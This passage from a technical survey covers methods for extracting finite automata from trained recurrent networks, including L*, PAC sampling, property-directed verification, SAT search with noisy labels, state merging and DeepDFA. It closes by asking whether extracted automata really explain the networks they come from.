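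The grid was too fine even at its coarsest setting, which gives about 10¹⁵ cells for 50 hidden values. For GRUs with 100 units and ten-state targets, the DFAs averaged 103,488 states and could read only about a third of the words of 100 symbols. For networks with 500 units and the same targets, the DFAs could read no words of 50 symbols or more. On the words they could read, the grid DFAs usually agreed with the network at least 98% of the time. But with so many cells, nearly every vector may have had its own cell, in which case the DFA had only memorised the network's labels.

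Clustering was more competitive, matching the new method on GRUs with five-state targets and coming close on 500-unit GRUs with ten-state targets. It was clearly worse on LSTMs. Weiss and colleagues do not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that an LSTM's memory values have no upper bound, so a few large ones could dominate the distances that k-means uses. Clustering was also slower in most settings, with average times of 22 to 290 seconds, compared with 3 to 31 seconds for the new method.

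The column without precautions shows how much the method depends on them. Without the large first split and the random words, agreement fell to between 54% and 75% across all settings and word lengths. In 17 of the 18 settings, the average DFA had between 1.7 and 2.5 states. The program had usually accepted the first hypothesis of L* without finding a counterexample, as in the grammar 5 example. Weiss and colleagues removed both precautions together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

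They also tried leaving out the hidden states. With up to 1,000 random words per equivalence query, L* extracted all seven Tomita grammars, in about ten seconds each, and many of the random DFAs. These results may understate the value of hidden states, since small random DFAs are probably easy to check with random words, which soon visit most of their states. Hidden states were more useful on balanced parentheses, where random words rarely contain the nesting needed to refute a hypothesis.

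### Random words with a guarantee

Angluin had already suggested random testing as a substitute for equivalence queries in 1987. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, used it to build DFAs from neural networks. The user chooses a probability distribution over words, a tolerated error ε and a tolerated risk δ. At the i-th equivalence query, the program draws

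n(i) = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

words, rounded up, and compares the labels. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the program accepts the hypothesis.

The reasoning extends the earlier bound for random samples to a series of hypotheses. A hypothesis that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of words passes n(i) independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ⁽ⁱ⁾, which is at most e^(−ε·n(i)) = δ/2ⁱ. Over all queries, these probabilities add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ, so the probability of ever accepting such a hypothesis is at most δ, no matter how many hypotheses L* proposes. An accepted DFA is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

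With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first query needs 369 words, and each later query needs about 69 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 993. With ε = δ = 0.05%, the first query needs 16,589 words, which is still a small job for a computer. The formula doesn't include the size of the network or the number of states in the hypothesis.

Sampling only bounds the share of mistakes, whereas true equivalence queries lead to the exact language. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) draws the same contrast. The bound also holds only for the chosen distribution, which may rarely produce long words. If a word gains another symbol with probability 10/11 at each step, words have ten symbols on average, and fewer than 1% have 49 symbols or more. A DFA could be wrong about all of these and still be within the 1% bound.

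Random testing can miss rare words even when they are short. Suppose that a network accepts only a 20-bit password, as in the earlier example. The program's first hypothesis rejects everything. If the program tests it on 369 random 20-bit words, the chance of hitting the password is about 1 in 2,800, so the program will almost certainly accept the hypothesis. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the DFA disagrees with the network on only about one word in a million, but that word is the only one the network has learned to accept.

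The guarantee also assumes that L* finishes, which it may not do if the network's language isn't regular. Mayr and Yovine therefore limit the number of states and the length of the words in membership queries. If the program reaches a limit before a DFA passes the test, the DFA it returns has no guarantee.

Sampling uses only the network's outputs, so it isn't limited to recurrent networks. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) uses the same formula to learn tree automata from transformers, which have no recurrent states to search. The samples are random trees instead of random words, so the guarantee is relative to the distribution over trees.

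### Using the hypothesis to choose the tests

Conformance testing, which engineers use to check whether a device follows a specification, offers another way to choose words. It builds each test from the hypothesis, starting with an access word that leads to one of its states. Together, the access words reach every state. A few further symbols then try out what happens next, and a suffix that separates states checks whether the network has ended up in a state that behaves as the hypothesis predicts.

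A classic version, the W-method, has a guarantee that doesn't depend on a distribution. If the hypothesis has n states and the target has at most m, the method tests all words that consist of an access word, up to m − n + 1 arbitrary symbols and a separating suffix. If the hypothesis labels all these words correctly, it is equivalent to the target.

The second hypothesis for grammar 5 had three states, with the access words ε, 0 and 1 and the separating suffixes ε and 0. If the target has at most four states, the middle part needs up to two symbols. This gives 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 combinations, but only 23 different words. One of them is 011, which consists of the access word 0, the middle part 11 and the empty suffix. The test finds the mistake because the hypothesis accepts this word and the network rejects it.

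Nobody knows m for a trained network, and the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of missing states. With two symbols, ten missing states require 4,095 different middle parts for each access word and suffix, and twenty require about 4.2 million. In practice, programs therefore sample these tests at random, which loses the guarantee but still reaches states that ordinary random words would rarely visit.

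Muškardin, Aichernig, Pill and Tappler (2022) combined active automata learning with this kind of model-guided testing in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They found counterexamples to DFAs that other extraction methods had accepted as correct, including words that the networks misclassified because of poor generalisation. These results are good evidence that a hypothesis can pass other checks and still be wrong. They can't show that the DFAs from model-guided testing are correct, because that method also stops when it finds no more counterexamples.

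How informative the tests are depends on the hypothesis. For the password network, the first hypothesis has a single state, whose access word is ε, so the program is again trying random words. Once L* has received the password, its next hypothesis has states reached partway through the password, and the tests can start from each of them.

### Checking one property at a time

Often the user only wants to know whether the network ever accepts something it shouldn't, and doesn't need a complete description of the network. For example, a network trained to recognise valid XML documents should never accept one in which an opening tag has no closing tag after it. This requirement is regular as long as the set of tags is finite, even though the language of valid XML isn't.

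Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use such a requirement to guide the learning. The user supplies a DFA, the specification, that accepts every word the network may accept. Whenever L* proposes a hypothesis, the program proceeds in three steps:

1. It checks whether the hypothesis accepts any word that the specification rejects. Both are DFAs, so this is quick and exact.
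2. If there is such a word, it runs the network on it. If the network accepts the word too, the program has found a real violation and stops. If the network rejects it, the word is a counterexample to the hypothesis and goes back to L*.
3. If there is no such word, it draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Any such word goes back to L*. If none turns up, the program reports that the network satisfies the specification.

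A reported violation is certain, because the program has run the network on the word. A positive result has only a probabilistic guarantee, as with PAC sampling. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random word violates the specification with probability below ε. This conclusion holds even if the hypothesis accepts many words that the network rejects.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 LSTM networks on random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols. They made 138 specifications by turning some rejecting states of these DFAs into accepting ones, so that each specification allowed more words than the network was supposed to accept. They then compared their method with two alternatives. One tests the network on random words, and the other extracts a DFA with L* and PAC sampling and then checks this DFA against the specification. They set both ε and δ to 0.05% and limited each run to ten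 minutes.

| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time (seconds) | Average length of the violating word | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction first, then checking | 30 | 444 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed checking | 109 | 21 | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting a full DFA first was a poor strategy because L* spent its time on details of the network that were irrelevant to the specification. Its final DFAs averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for property-directed checking. Random testing found the most violations, so property-directed checking missed at least 13. But property-directed checking was more than four times as fast, and a violation with 11 symbols is much easier to understand than one with 111.

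Loops in the hypothesis can also show whether a single mistake is part of a pattern. In one case, the network wrongly accepted abcee, and the prefix abce formed a loop in the hypothesis. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated this loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting word. They call this a "faulty flow". A program then searched for such loops, counting a loop as faulty if more than 20 of its first 100 repetitions gave a violation. It found one for 81 of the 109 violations.

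In a second experiment, they trained seven networks to recognise chains of contacts between people, using data from places such as a hospital and a school. The specification allowed any path in the contact network, even if the meetings were in the wrong order. The property-directed method found a violation of length two in every network, in 0.41 seconds on average. Random testing was about as fast, but the violations it found averaged 13 symbols. The property-directed method's final hypotheses had only two states. Such a DFA is enough to expose a mistake, but it describes the network poorly because the learning stops at the first violation.

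Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, take a related approach that continues past the first mistake. They learn a DFA for the violations, which are the words that the network accepts and the specification forbids. If this DFA accepts no words, the network probably has few violations under the chosen distribution. If it accepts any, the network certainly violates the specification, and the DFA describes approximately how. A DFA for the violations is probably more useful for understanding a network's errors than a DFA for everything the network accepts.

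### The TAYSIR competition

Researchers usually test extraction methods on networks they have trained themselves. TAYSIR, a competition held in spring 2023, gave all participants the same networks. The organisers trained over 10,000 networks and selected a small number for two tracks, one for classifiers and one for networks that output probabilities (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). Over 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted.

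The classification track had eleven tasks. For each, teams received a trained network and the validation data from its training, and had to submit a simpler model, of any kind, that gave the same labels. Seven networks had learned regular languages from MLRegTest, the benchmark that Soubki and Heinz used for state merging. Two had learned to tell enzymes from other proteins. The other two had learned context-free languages, which can contain nested structure, from Omphalos, an earlier competition.

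Five of the ten recurrent networks were bidirectional, so they also read each word from right to left. Their vectors for a prefix can therefore depend on later symbols, so methods that treat these vectors as the states of a left-to-right automaton don't directly apply. The eleventh network was a small transformer.

The organisers used k-means on the hidden states as a baseline. They left out networks for which this worked perfectly, so its poor results in the competition don't show that clustering is bad in general. The table compares the baseline's error, meaning its disagreement with the network, with the lowest error any team achieved.

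| Task | Network | Language or data | Network's own accuracy (%) | Lowest error (%) | Baseline error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | simple RNN | regular | 99.8 | 7.5 | 44.8 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | simple RNN, GRU, LSTM | regular | 99.7 to 100 | 0 to 0.001 | 49.8 to 52.1 |
| 1.7 | transformer | regular | 100 | 0 | not listed |
| 1.8 | GRU | enzymes | 73.0 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| 1.9 | simple RNN | context-free | 63.9 | 0.7 | 92.7 |
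| 1.10 | GRU | context-free | 64.7 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 1.11 | LSTM | enzymes | 59.8 | 0.8 | 71.0 |

For six of the seven regular-language networks, the best models made almost no errors on the test set. The exception was task 1.1, even though its network was a simple RNN with 32 units per layer and 99.8% accuracy.

The official ranking is less informative than the error rates. Error made up only half of a model's score, and the rest came from its memory use and running time relative to the network. The software that ran the submissions used about 120 megabytes even for a model that always gave the same answer, and this amount varied with the software version. On the solved tasks, memory use determined the order of the teams. The overall winner was the team EdiMuskardin, which has the same name as the model-guided testing work's lead author. Eyraud and colleagues didn't know the teams' methods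 when they wrote their report, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether this kind of testing was responsible for the win.

Some of the low error rates are less impressive when compared with the error of a model that gives every word the same label. On task 1.9, the errors of the baseline and of the third-placed entry by error rate, 92.7416% and 7.2584%, add up to exactly 100%, most likely because one accepted every word and the other rejected every word. A constant answer would then have an error of about 7% on tasks 1.9 and 1.10 and 29% on task 1.11, so the winning models, with errors between 0.7% and 1.5%, reproduced much of these networks' behaviour. On task 1.8, two teams and the baseline had the same error, 32.69795%, and the best entry reached 32.677%, so apparently nobody found a simple model of that network that did noticeably better than a constant answer.

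## Learning from words the network has labelled

One can also choose all the words in advance instead of using queries. The network labels them, and a program fits a DFA to the resulting sample. The program can use an exact SAT search, a state-merging heuristic such as RPNI or EDSM, or one of the newer methods below. This avoids approximating equivalence queries, but the program can't get labels for words outside the sample, so the result depends heavily on which words are in it.

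### Which words to label

The most thorough sample contains all words up to some length. If the network's language has a minimal DFA with eleven states over two symbols, the labels of all words of up to 20 symbols determine it. That is about 2.1 million words, which is many but not impossible to label. Because no label is missing, the search takes only polynomial time.

A larger alphabet rules this out. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on simple email addresses, which use 38 symbols. There are also about 2.1 million words of up to four of these symbols, but the shortest valid addresses, such as a@b.com, have seven. A network that has learned to reject shorter words rejects all 2.1 million, so the smallest DFA for the sample has a single state. L* has a similar problem with this language. Weiss and colleagues gave their program one valid address at the start because it might otherwise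 have accepted a DFA that rejects everything.

Training words include many positive examples. But if the network labels all its training words correctly, the sample is the training set with its original labels. The program would have found the same DFA without the network, and the sample contains none of the network's mistakes.

Random words can reveal these mistakes, but nearly all of them may have the same label. A random word of 20 symbols has about a one in a million chance of belonging to Tomita's grammar 1 (only 1s), and the same is true of grammar 2 (repetitions of 10). The usual remedy is to add words that the network should accept, but choosing them requires some idea of what it has learned.

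The number of random words matters too, because small random samples usually leave several minimal consistent DFAs, as Ulyantsev and colleagues found.

Few published studies seem to have run an exact SAT search on labels from a trained network, although Heule and Verwer's encoding would work as well with these labels as with any others. One likely reason is that an exact fit is very sensitive to mistakes in the labels.

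### What a single mistake costs

If a network accepts every word except one word w of n symbols, the minimal DFA has n + 2 states, whereas one state would be enough without the exception. The word w has n + 1 prefixes, including ε and w itself. After each prefix, exactly one suffix leads to rejection, and its length is different for each prefix, so the prefixes need n + 1 different states. One more state is needed for words that are not prefixes of w, because the DFA accepts them and all their continuations. Any DFA that agrees with the network on all words of up to n + 1 symbols needs at least n + 2 states.

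The DFA can use the same states for several misclassified words near their beginnings and ends, but it needs separate states for their middles. If the network wrongly rejected ten random words of 20 symbols over a two-symbol alphabet, the DFA would need about 150 states.

A sparser sample leaves the solver more freedom, so it may account for a wrong label with an arrow that also mislabels many other words. In a *DeepDFA* experiment that shows this, the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in samples from the Tomita grammars and gave the samples to DFA-Inductor, the exact SAT tool. For grammar 1, which needs two states, the tool returned a twelve-state DFA that labelled only 95% of the test words correctly. For grammar 2, which needs three, it returned a ten-state DFA with 94% accuracy. On the other five grammars it ran out of memory. With clean labels, it had found the right automaton for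 all seven.

These labels came from the grammars, with no network involved. The researchers also trained recurrent networks on the same noisy samples and extracted DFAs with Weiss and colleagues' method. For five of the seven grammars these DFAs always had the right number of states, and average accuracy was at least 99.9% on all seven. A network trained on data with scattered errors can therefore label words more accurately than the data does. The researchers picked the networks that did best on a set of clean words, which probably helped. On grammar 6, however, the extracted DFAs averaged 107 states instead of three, even though they were 99.9% accurate.

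### Networks that have learned badly

Weiss and colleagues also tried their method on networks that had clearly failed to learn their language, unlike the nearly perfect networks in the last example. They generated ten random DFAs, each with ten states and ten symbols, and trained four networks on each DFA. The networks reached only 74% to 79% accuracy on the test set. No extraction finished within its time limit, so the method returned L*'s latest hypothesis. The table shows averages for the shortest and longest time limits, with fidelity measured on the networks' training words.

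| Network and hidden units | Network's accuracy (%) | States after 50 s | States after 1,000 s | Fidelity after 50 s (%) | Fidelity after 1,000 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 74 | 116 | 810 | 85 | 90 |
| LSTM, 100 | 78 | 113 | 728 | 77 | 83 |
| GRU, 50 | 75 | 132 | 830 | 86 | 90 |
| GRU, 100 | 79 | 141 | 780 | 77 | 82 |

Running L* for twenty times as long added about 600 to 700 states and only four to six percentage points of fidelity. L* spent most of the time filling the observation table. In every 1,000-second run, L* spent at least 314 seconds on a single revision of its hypothesis, while the average equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds.

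Used as a surrogate, the ten-state target has 74% to 79% fidelity on the test words. For the networks with 100 units, the extracted DFAs had over 700 states, but their fidelity was only three to five percentage points higher. The comparison is rough because the two fidelities were measured on different words, but it suggests that most of these states described very little of the networks' behaviour.

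L* can produce a large, inaccurate DFA even when the network is highly accurate. The email network had 100% accuracy on both training and test words, but after 178 seconds L* proposed a DFA with 134 states that did hardly better than guessing on the training words. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned.

### When L* can ignore errors

L* doesn't always reproduce every error in the answers it learns from. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) used random DFAs with 20 to 60 states rather than trained networks. They corrupted the DFAs' answers and tested whether the DFA learned by an L*-style algorithm was closer to the original than the corrupted answers were. The algorithm used random words averaging 99 symbols in place of equivalence queries and stopped after at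 most 250 hypotheses.

In the first test, each word had a small, fixed probability of getting the wrong label:

| Labels flipped (%) | Words on which the learned DFA and the original disagree (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.15 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 |

When more than about 0.25% of the labels are flipped, the learned DFA is much less accurate than the noisy labels, and at 1% it has more than twelve times as many errors. Below that threshold, learning removes most of the noise. Ye and colleagues got a similar result when they altered random symbols in the words instead of flipping labels.

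Even below the threshold, the learned DFAs had about twice as many states as the originals, because the learner rarely stops by itself. It tests its fortieth hypothesis on about 6,600 random words, so if 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the test will almost certainly include a few mislabelled words. The learner then treats these as counterexamples, even if the hypothesis is already correct. Ye and colleagues reduced the size of the DFAs by about a third by saving the hypothesis every ten rounds and returning the smallest saved hypothesis that hardly differed from the last one.

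The length of the test words also made a large difference. With 0.1% of labels flipped, learning reduced the error about tenfold when words averaged 99 or 199 symbols, but only about twofold when they averaged 9 or 999. Ye and colleagues suggest that very short words don't distinguish languages well enough, and that very long ones make the learner fit the noise.

In another test, the errors followed a rule. Each symbol added a fixed positive or negative number to a running total, and the corrupted device also accepted every word whose total was zero or less. Learning never helped here, even when the rule changed fewer than 0.05% of the labels. On average, the learned DFA was closer to the corrupted device than to the original.

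A network's mistakes probably resemble these rule-based errors more than random flips. The network is a fixed function, and words that lead to similar hidden vectors tend to get the same label, so one mistake often comes with many related ones. For example, Khmelnitsky and colleagues found loops, where a network went on accepting forbidden words however many times part of the word was repeated. If the mistakes do follow rules, L* will learn them along with the rest of the network's behaviour.

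### Allowing a limited number of disagreements

A user who wants a small DFA can give up the exact fit. Ulyantsev and colleagues extended the SAT encoding so that the DFA may disagree with up to K labels. Each labelled node v of the prefix tree gets a new variable f(v), which is true if the DFA is allowed to get that label wrong. For a positive node, the clause ¬x(v,i) ∨ z(i), which says that the node's colour must accept, becomes

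¬x(v,i) ∨ z(i) ∨ f(v)

and the clauses for negative nodes change in the same way. Further clauses keep a list of at most K nodes whose f(v) may be true. The list has to be in increasing order, because the solver would otherwise try the same set of exceptions in every possible order.

Ulyantsev and colleagues designed this for samples with wrong labels, but it suits extraction just as well, with K as the number of words on which the surrogate may differ from the network. With 1,000 words and K = 10, the result is a smallest DFA with at least 99% fidelity on the sample. Running the search with several values of K would show how many more states each increase in fidelity requires.

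Allowing exceptions makes the search harder. Any label might be an exception, so no two nodes are certain to conflict, and the program can no longer use the clauses about conflicting nodes or the clique that fixes some colours in advance. The number of possible sets of exceptions also grows quickly, with over 600 million ways to choose four labels out of 350.

Ulyantsev and colleagues measured how long a solver took to prove that no DFA of a given size fitted a sample of words. They generated each sample from a DFA with one state more than the solver was allowed, using 50 words per allowed state.

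| States allowed | 1% of labels may be wrong | 2% of labels may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 s | 46 s |
| 6 | 110 s | 582 s |
| 7 | 995 s | over 1,800 s |

Seven states with 1% exceptions took about as long as twenty states had taken in their tests with no exceptions at all.

If a solution exists, a heuristic is often faster. The best one in the comparison was an evolutionary algorithm that changes the arrows of a DFA at random, keeps improvements, and chooses the accepting states that fit the sample best for the current arrows. The SAT method was slightly faster only for fewer than seven states, small samples and at most 4% wrong labels. With more errors, the evolutionary algorithm was clearly better. But it can't prove that no smaller DFA exists, so its answer may not be minimal.

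### Weighting the words by the network's confidence

Counting disagreements gives every word the same weight, although a network's confidence often varies from word to word. *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles* (Wu, 2020), a university course report, proposes using this confidence through an oracle Q that gives each word x a score between −1 and 1. The sign of the score is the label, and its absolute value |Q(x)| is the confidence. An RNN whose last layer is a tanh function produces such scores directly. The user can also multiply the scores by a factor that shrinks as words get longer, for instance because the network was not trained on long words.

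The distance d(Q, A) between the oracle and a DFA A is the sum of |Q(x)| over all words x on which they give different labels. The task is to find the smallest DFA with d(Q, A) ≤ η, where the user chooses η. Wu scales the confidences |Q(x)| to add up to 1 over all words, so the distance is the probability that the oracle and A disagree on a word drawn in proportion to the network's confidence.

Some DFA always satisfies the condition, though it may be huge. The confidences have a finite sum, so a finite set of words accounts for all but η of the total, and for any finite set of labelled words there is a DFA that reproduces the labels.

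For the network that accepts everything except w, the one-state DFA that accepts every word has a distance of exactly |Q(w)|. If η is at least that large, the n + 1 extra states disappear. An important rule that rarely applies, such as the 20-bit password, would also disappear unless the network is much more confident about the password than about other words.

Wu searches for the smallest DFA by adapting the encoding by Heule and Verwer. He replaces the clauses that enforce each label with a single condition that the confidences of the mislabelled words add up to at most η. A SAT solver can't add real numbers, so he uses the SMT solver Z3 and the integer programming solver Gurobi. He also tries a version of the encoding that works backwards from the ends of the words. This version is somewhat smaller and moderately faster.

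The sample consists of all words up to some length k. If the longer words carry at most η of the total weight, then the smallest DFA that fits the sample within η has no more states than the true optimum, and its distance over all words is at most 2η. The number of words needed depends on how quickly the weight falls with length. Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and η = 1%. If the total weight of the words of each length halves with each extra symbol, words of up to 6 symbols are enough, and there are 127 of them. If it falls by only a tenth, the sample must include words of up to 43 symbols, and there are nearly 18 trillion of them.

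Wu's experiments used that slower rate, with η at one millionth, which would require all words up to 131 symbols long. The actual samples must have been far smaller, so the guarantee of 2η doesn't apply to them. The experiments do show how hard the search is. The oracle's labels came from artificial languages, each made up of the words whose number of 1s is a multiple of n. Recognising such a language takes n states. With an exact fit, Z3's time grew exponentially with n, and with the weighted condition it seemed to grow even faster. Gurobi was much quicker, but its time still grew roughly exponentially.

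Wu points out that these languages may be unusually hard and suggests trying the Tomita grammars next. He describes RNNs as a motivation but did not test any, so it is unknown how well the idea would work on a real network. That depends on whether the network's confidences reflect how likely its labels are to be correct. If a network is very confident about its mistakes, the smallest DFA within η will have to reproduce them.

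Wu also describes a polynomial-time algorithm that explores prefixes one at a time and treats two as the same state if the oracle gives nearly the same answers after both. The resulting DFA never has more states than the optimum, but the bound on its error is exponentially worse than η. The algorithm evaluates each state using a single prefix, so a few errors after that prefix can make it add a transition that is wrong for every other word passing through the state.

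### Merging states with similar hidden vectors

All of these methods use only labels or scores. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, also use the hidden vectors, but without queries. They run the network on a set of words and build the prefix tree. Each node gets the network's label for that prefix and the hidden vector it reached. The program then merges two nodes if

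- both accept or both reject, and
- the cosine of the angle between their hidden vectors is above 1 − κ, where κ is a small number that the user chooses.

The merged node keeps all the arrows of both nodes. If this leaves it with two arrows for the same symbol, the program converts the result into a DFA. Finally, the program applies standard minimisation. Unlike k-means, this method doesn't need the number of states to be fixed in advance. But it checks only the labels of the two nodes being merged, whereas RPNI also checks those of the nodes below them, so a bad merge can produce wrong labels elsewhere in the tree.

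The argument for the method is that trained networks often become saturated, with nearly every hidden unit close to −1 or 1. A fully saturated network with d units has at most 2ᵈ different hidden vectors, so it is a DFA. If two such vectors differ in one of 100 units, their cosine is 0.98. Merrill and Tsilivis used κ = 0.01, so their program merges vectors only if their cosine is above 0.99 and would keep these two apart.

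The networks were simple RNNs with 100 hidden units, trained on the Tomita grammars with 100,000 words of 100 symbols until they made no errors, even on longer words. The extraction used words of only ten symbols, about half of them in the language and half random. With 300 words, the method found the right DFA for grammars 1 to 6 in all five runs. For grammar 7 it succeeded in three of the five, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. K-means with 20 clusters also solved the first six grammars, but for grammar 7 it gave a one-state DFA with 57% accuracy.

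The method needed only about 25 words for grammar 5. That is close to the 27 membership queries in the L* example for the same grammar, but each word also provides labels and vectors for its prefixes, so the method used more information than 25 membership queries would provide.

On grammar 2, setting κ = 0.5 merged so many nodes that the resulting DFA accepted only the empty word. With κ = 0.01, the DFA was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation then removed. It therefore seems safer to choose κ too small than too large, as long as there are enough words.

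The most interesting result is that further training can make it easier to extract the right DFA from a network that is already accurate. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on the development set within one or two epochs, but Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them for about twenty more. On grammar 6, they extracted DFAs from the same network after 2 epochs and after 20. The network was equally accurate at both points, but they needed far fewer words to extract the right DFA from the later version. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall during training, though it sometimes jumped suddenly upwards.

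Merrill and Tsilivis call this "implicit merging". They tentatively suggest that the weights keep growing during training, which pushes the hidden units closer to −1 and 1. The observation fits with van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, whose hidden states merged as its training loss reached zero. It also means that an automaton can be easier to extract from one network than from another that gives the same labels, although a black-box method would get the same result from both.

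### Inputs that are numbers

Many recurrent networks read measurements, such as temperatures or prices, instead of symbols from a fixed alphabet. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* extends Merrill and Tsilivis's method to this case. The user divides the possible inputs into finitely many ranges. Each arrow is labelled with an interval within one of these ranges, and the program widens the interval to include each new number that belongs there. Each state has a box containing all the hidden vectors reached there so far. Two states can merge if they have the same label and the centres of their boxes point in nearly the same direction.

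To test this, the researchers adapted the Tomita grammars to numbers between −10 and 10, with negative and non-negative numbers replacing the two symbols. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on all test words for both the original and adapted grammars, and each grammar's automaton had the same number of states in both versions.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because these languages depend only on whether each number is negative. If the user already knows this and divides the inputs at zero, the task is almost the same as with two symbols. On real data, finding the right ranges may be the hardest part. The user can tell that the ranges are too coarse if two sequences pass through the same ranges but the network labels them differently. No automaton with these ranges can then be right, so the user has to divide them further.

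The perfect scores also depend on the test words. The network for the original grammar 6 was 99.89% accurate, yet the three-state automaton extracted from it had 100% fidelity. If that is the correct automaton for grammar 6, it must disagree with the network on some words that were not in the fidelity test.

### Fitting an automaton without a network

If the goal is a small automaton for a dataset, training a separate recurrent network first may be unnecessary. *DeepDFA* introduces a small recurrent network that turns into a DFA during training. Its hidden vector h holds a probability for each state and starts as (1, 0, …, 0). Each symbol a has a matrix Tₐ, whose rows contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and reading a replaces h with h·Tₐ. At the end of the word, the network multiplies h by a vector containing each state's probability of accepting, which gives the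 probability that it accepts the word.

In a DFA, each row of Tₐ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent can't search such matrices directly, because it works by making small changes. DeepDFA therefore divides adjustable scores by a temperature and applies a softmax function to get each row. If two states have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first gets more than 99.99%. Training starts at a temperature of 1 and lowers it slightly after every epoch. At around 0.8, the rounded DFA was already as accurate as the probabilistic model. Minimisation then removes redundant states.

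DeepDFA found the right automaton for all seven Tomita grammars with 1% of the training labels flipped, the noise level at which exact SAT search failed. On grammar 5 it tolerated up to 15% wrong labels. Random DFAs with 30 states and three symbols were harder. With 1% noise, DeepDFA averaged 98.7% accuracy on them but returned DFAs with 55 states, while DFAs extracted from recurrent networks averaged 60% accuracy and 339 states. On the smallest random DFAs, with ten states and two symbols, extraction was more accurate, at 98% against DeepDFA's 94%, but its DFAs were more than ten times as large.

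DeepDFA doesn't guarantee a smallest DFA, and the user has to allow many more states than the target needs. For one target with 20 states, it worked best when allowed at least 70. A DFA learned from a dataset also doesn't explain another network trained on the same data, because that network may make different mistakes. To explain that network, someone would have to train DeepDFA on the network's labels, which the experiments did not include.

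## What an extracted automaton tells us about the network

Suppose that one of these methods has turned a trained network into a DFA, and someone offers the DFA as an explanation of the network. The argument from extraction to understanding has four premises:

1. The DFA agrees with the network on the words that matter.
2. It is small.
3. People can read a small DFA.
4. Reading it tells them how the network works.

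### Agreement on which words?

Fidelity depends on the distribution of words used to measure it, and changing the distribution can move it from nearly 100% to 50%. The email addresses that Weiss and colleagues used are an extreme case. An address in their language starts with a letter, followed by any number of letters and digits, an @, and at least one more letter or digit. It ends in .com or .net, or in .co. followed by two letters. The alphabet has 38 symbols.

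Only about 6 in 100 million words of ten symbols are valid addresses. There are 2 × 4 × 26 × 36⁴ ≈ 349 million valid addresses ending in .com or .net, since there are two endings, four possible places for the @, 26 choices for the first letter and 36 for each of the other four symbols. The longer ending adds 2 × 26 × 36² × 26² ≈ 46 million, which makes 395 million addresses among 38¹⁰ ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ words.

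Two automata would be poor surrogates for a network that accepts exactly these addresses. One has a single state and rejects every word. The other has seven states and accepts any word that ends in .com or .net. The table gives their fidelity on three sets of ten-symbol words.

| Test words | Rejects everything | Checks only the ending |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 99.999994% | 99.99991% |
| Half valid addresses, half random words | 50% | 94% |
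| Half valid addresses, half the same addresses with a letter in place of the @ | 50% | 50% |

On random words, both surrogates agree with the network almost perfectly, and the DFA that rejects everything makes about a fourteenth as many mistakes as the one that checks the ending. The DFA that checks the ending is clearly better on the second set, but it does no better than chance on the third because it ignores the @. A fidelity score therefore means little without the distribution of the test words and the score of a constant answer. Reporting agreement separately for the words the network accepts and the words it rejects also helps, because the DFA that rejects everything then scores 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

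Something like this seems to have happened when Weiss and colleagues applied k-means clustering to their email network. They got a DFA that rejects everything, although they tried up to 100 clusters and half of the words they took hidden vectors from were valid addresses. They kept the DFA that agreed best with the network on the test words, which they describe as uniformly sampled, with no control over the share of valid ones. If that means random strings over all 38 symbols, 2,000 of them would almost certainly include no valid address, and a DFA that rejects everything would score close to 100%. The network's own perfect test score would then be weak evidence too.

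### Can people read it?

A DFA that reproduces a network's scattered mistakes may need hundreds of states, so fidelity and size often conflict. Even if a DFA is both faithful and small, people may not understand it. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) gives the usual reasons for thinking that people can understand automata: they are easy to draw, a reader can check each step of a computation by hand, automata can generate example words, and their theory is well developed. These are good reasons, but they don't measure how well people understand automata.

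Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read minimal DFAs extracted from networks and then answered questions about those networks. The closest is probably the user study in *DeepSeer* (2023), which presents an interactive tool that explains recurrent networks through groups of hidden states. Each participant worked with one network and one tool. After a five-minute tutorial, they answered questions about the network's behaviour and had ten minutes to debug five wrong predictions. The study tested the tool as a whole, so a good result wouldn't show that people can read a DFA.

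*STL* (2023) uses an experimental design that would suit automata better. In its experiment, 62 adults judged whether a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, guaranteed that the blue team would win a game of capture the flag. Researchers studying extraction could similarly show people a DFA extracted from a network and ask them which words the network accepts.

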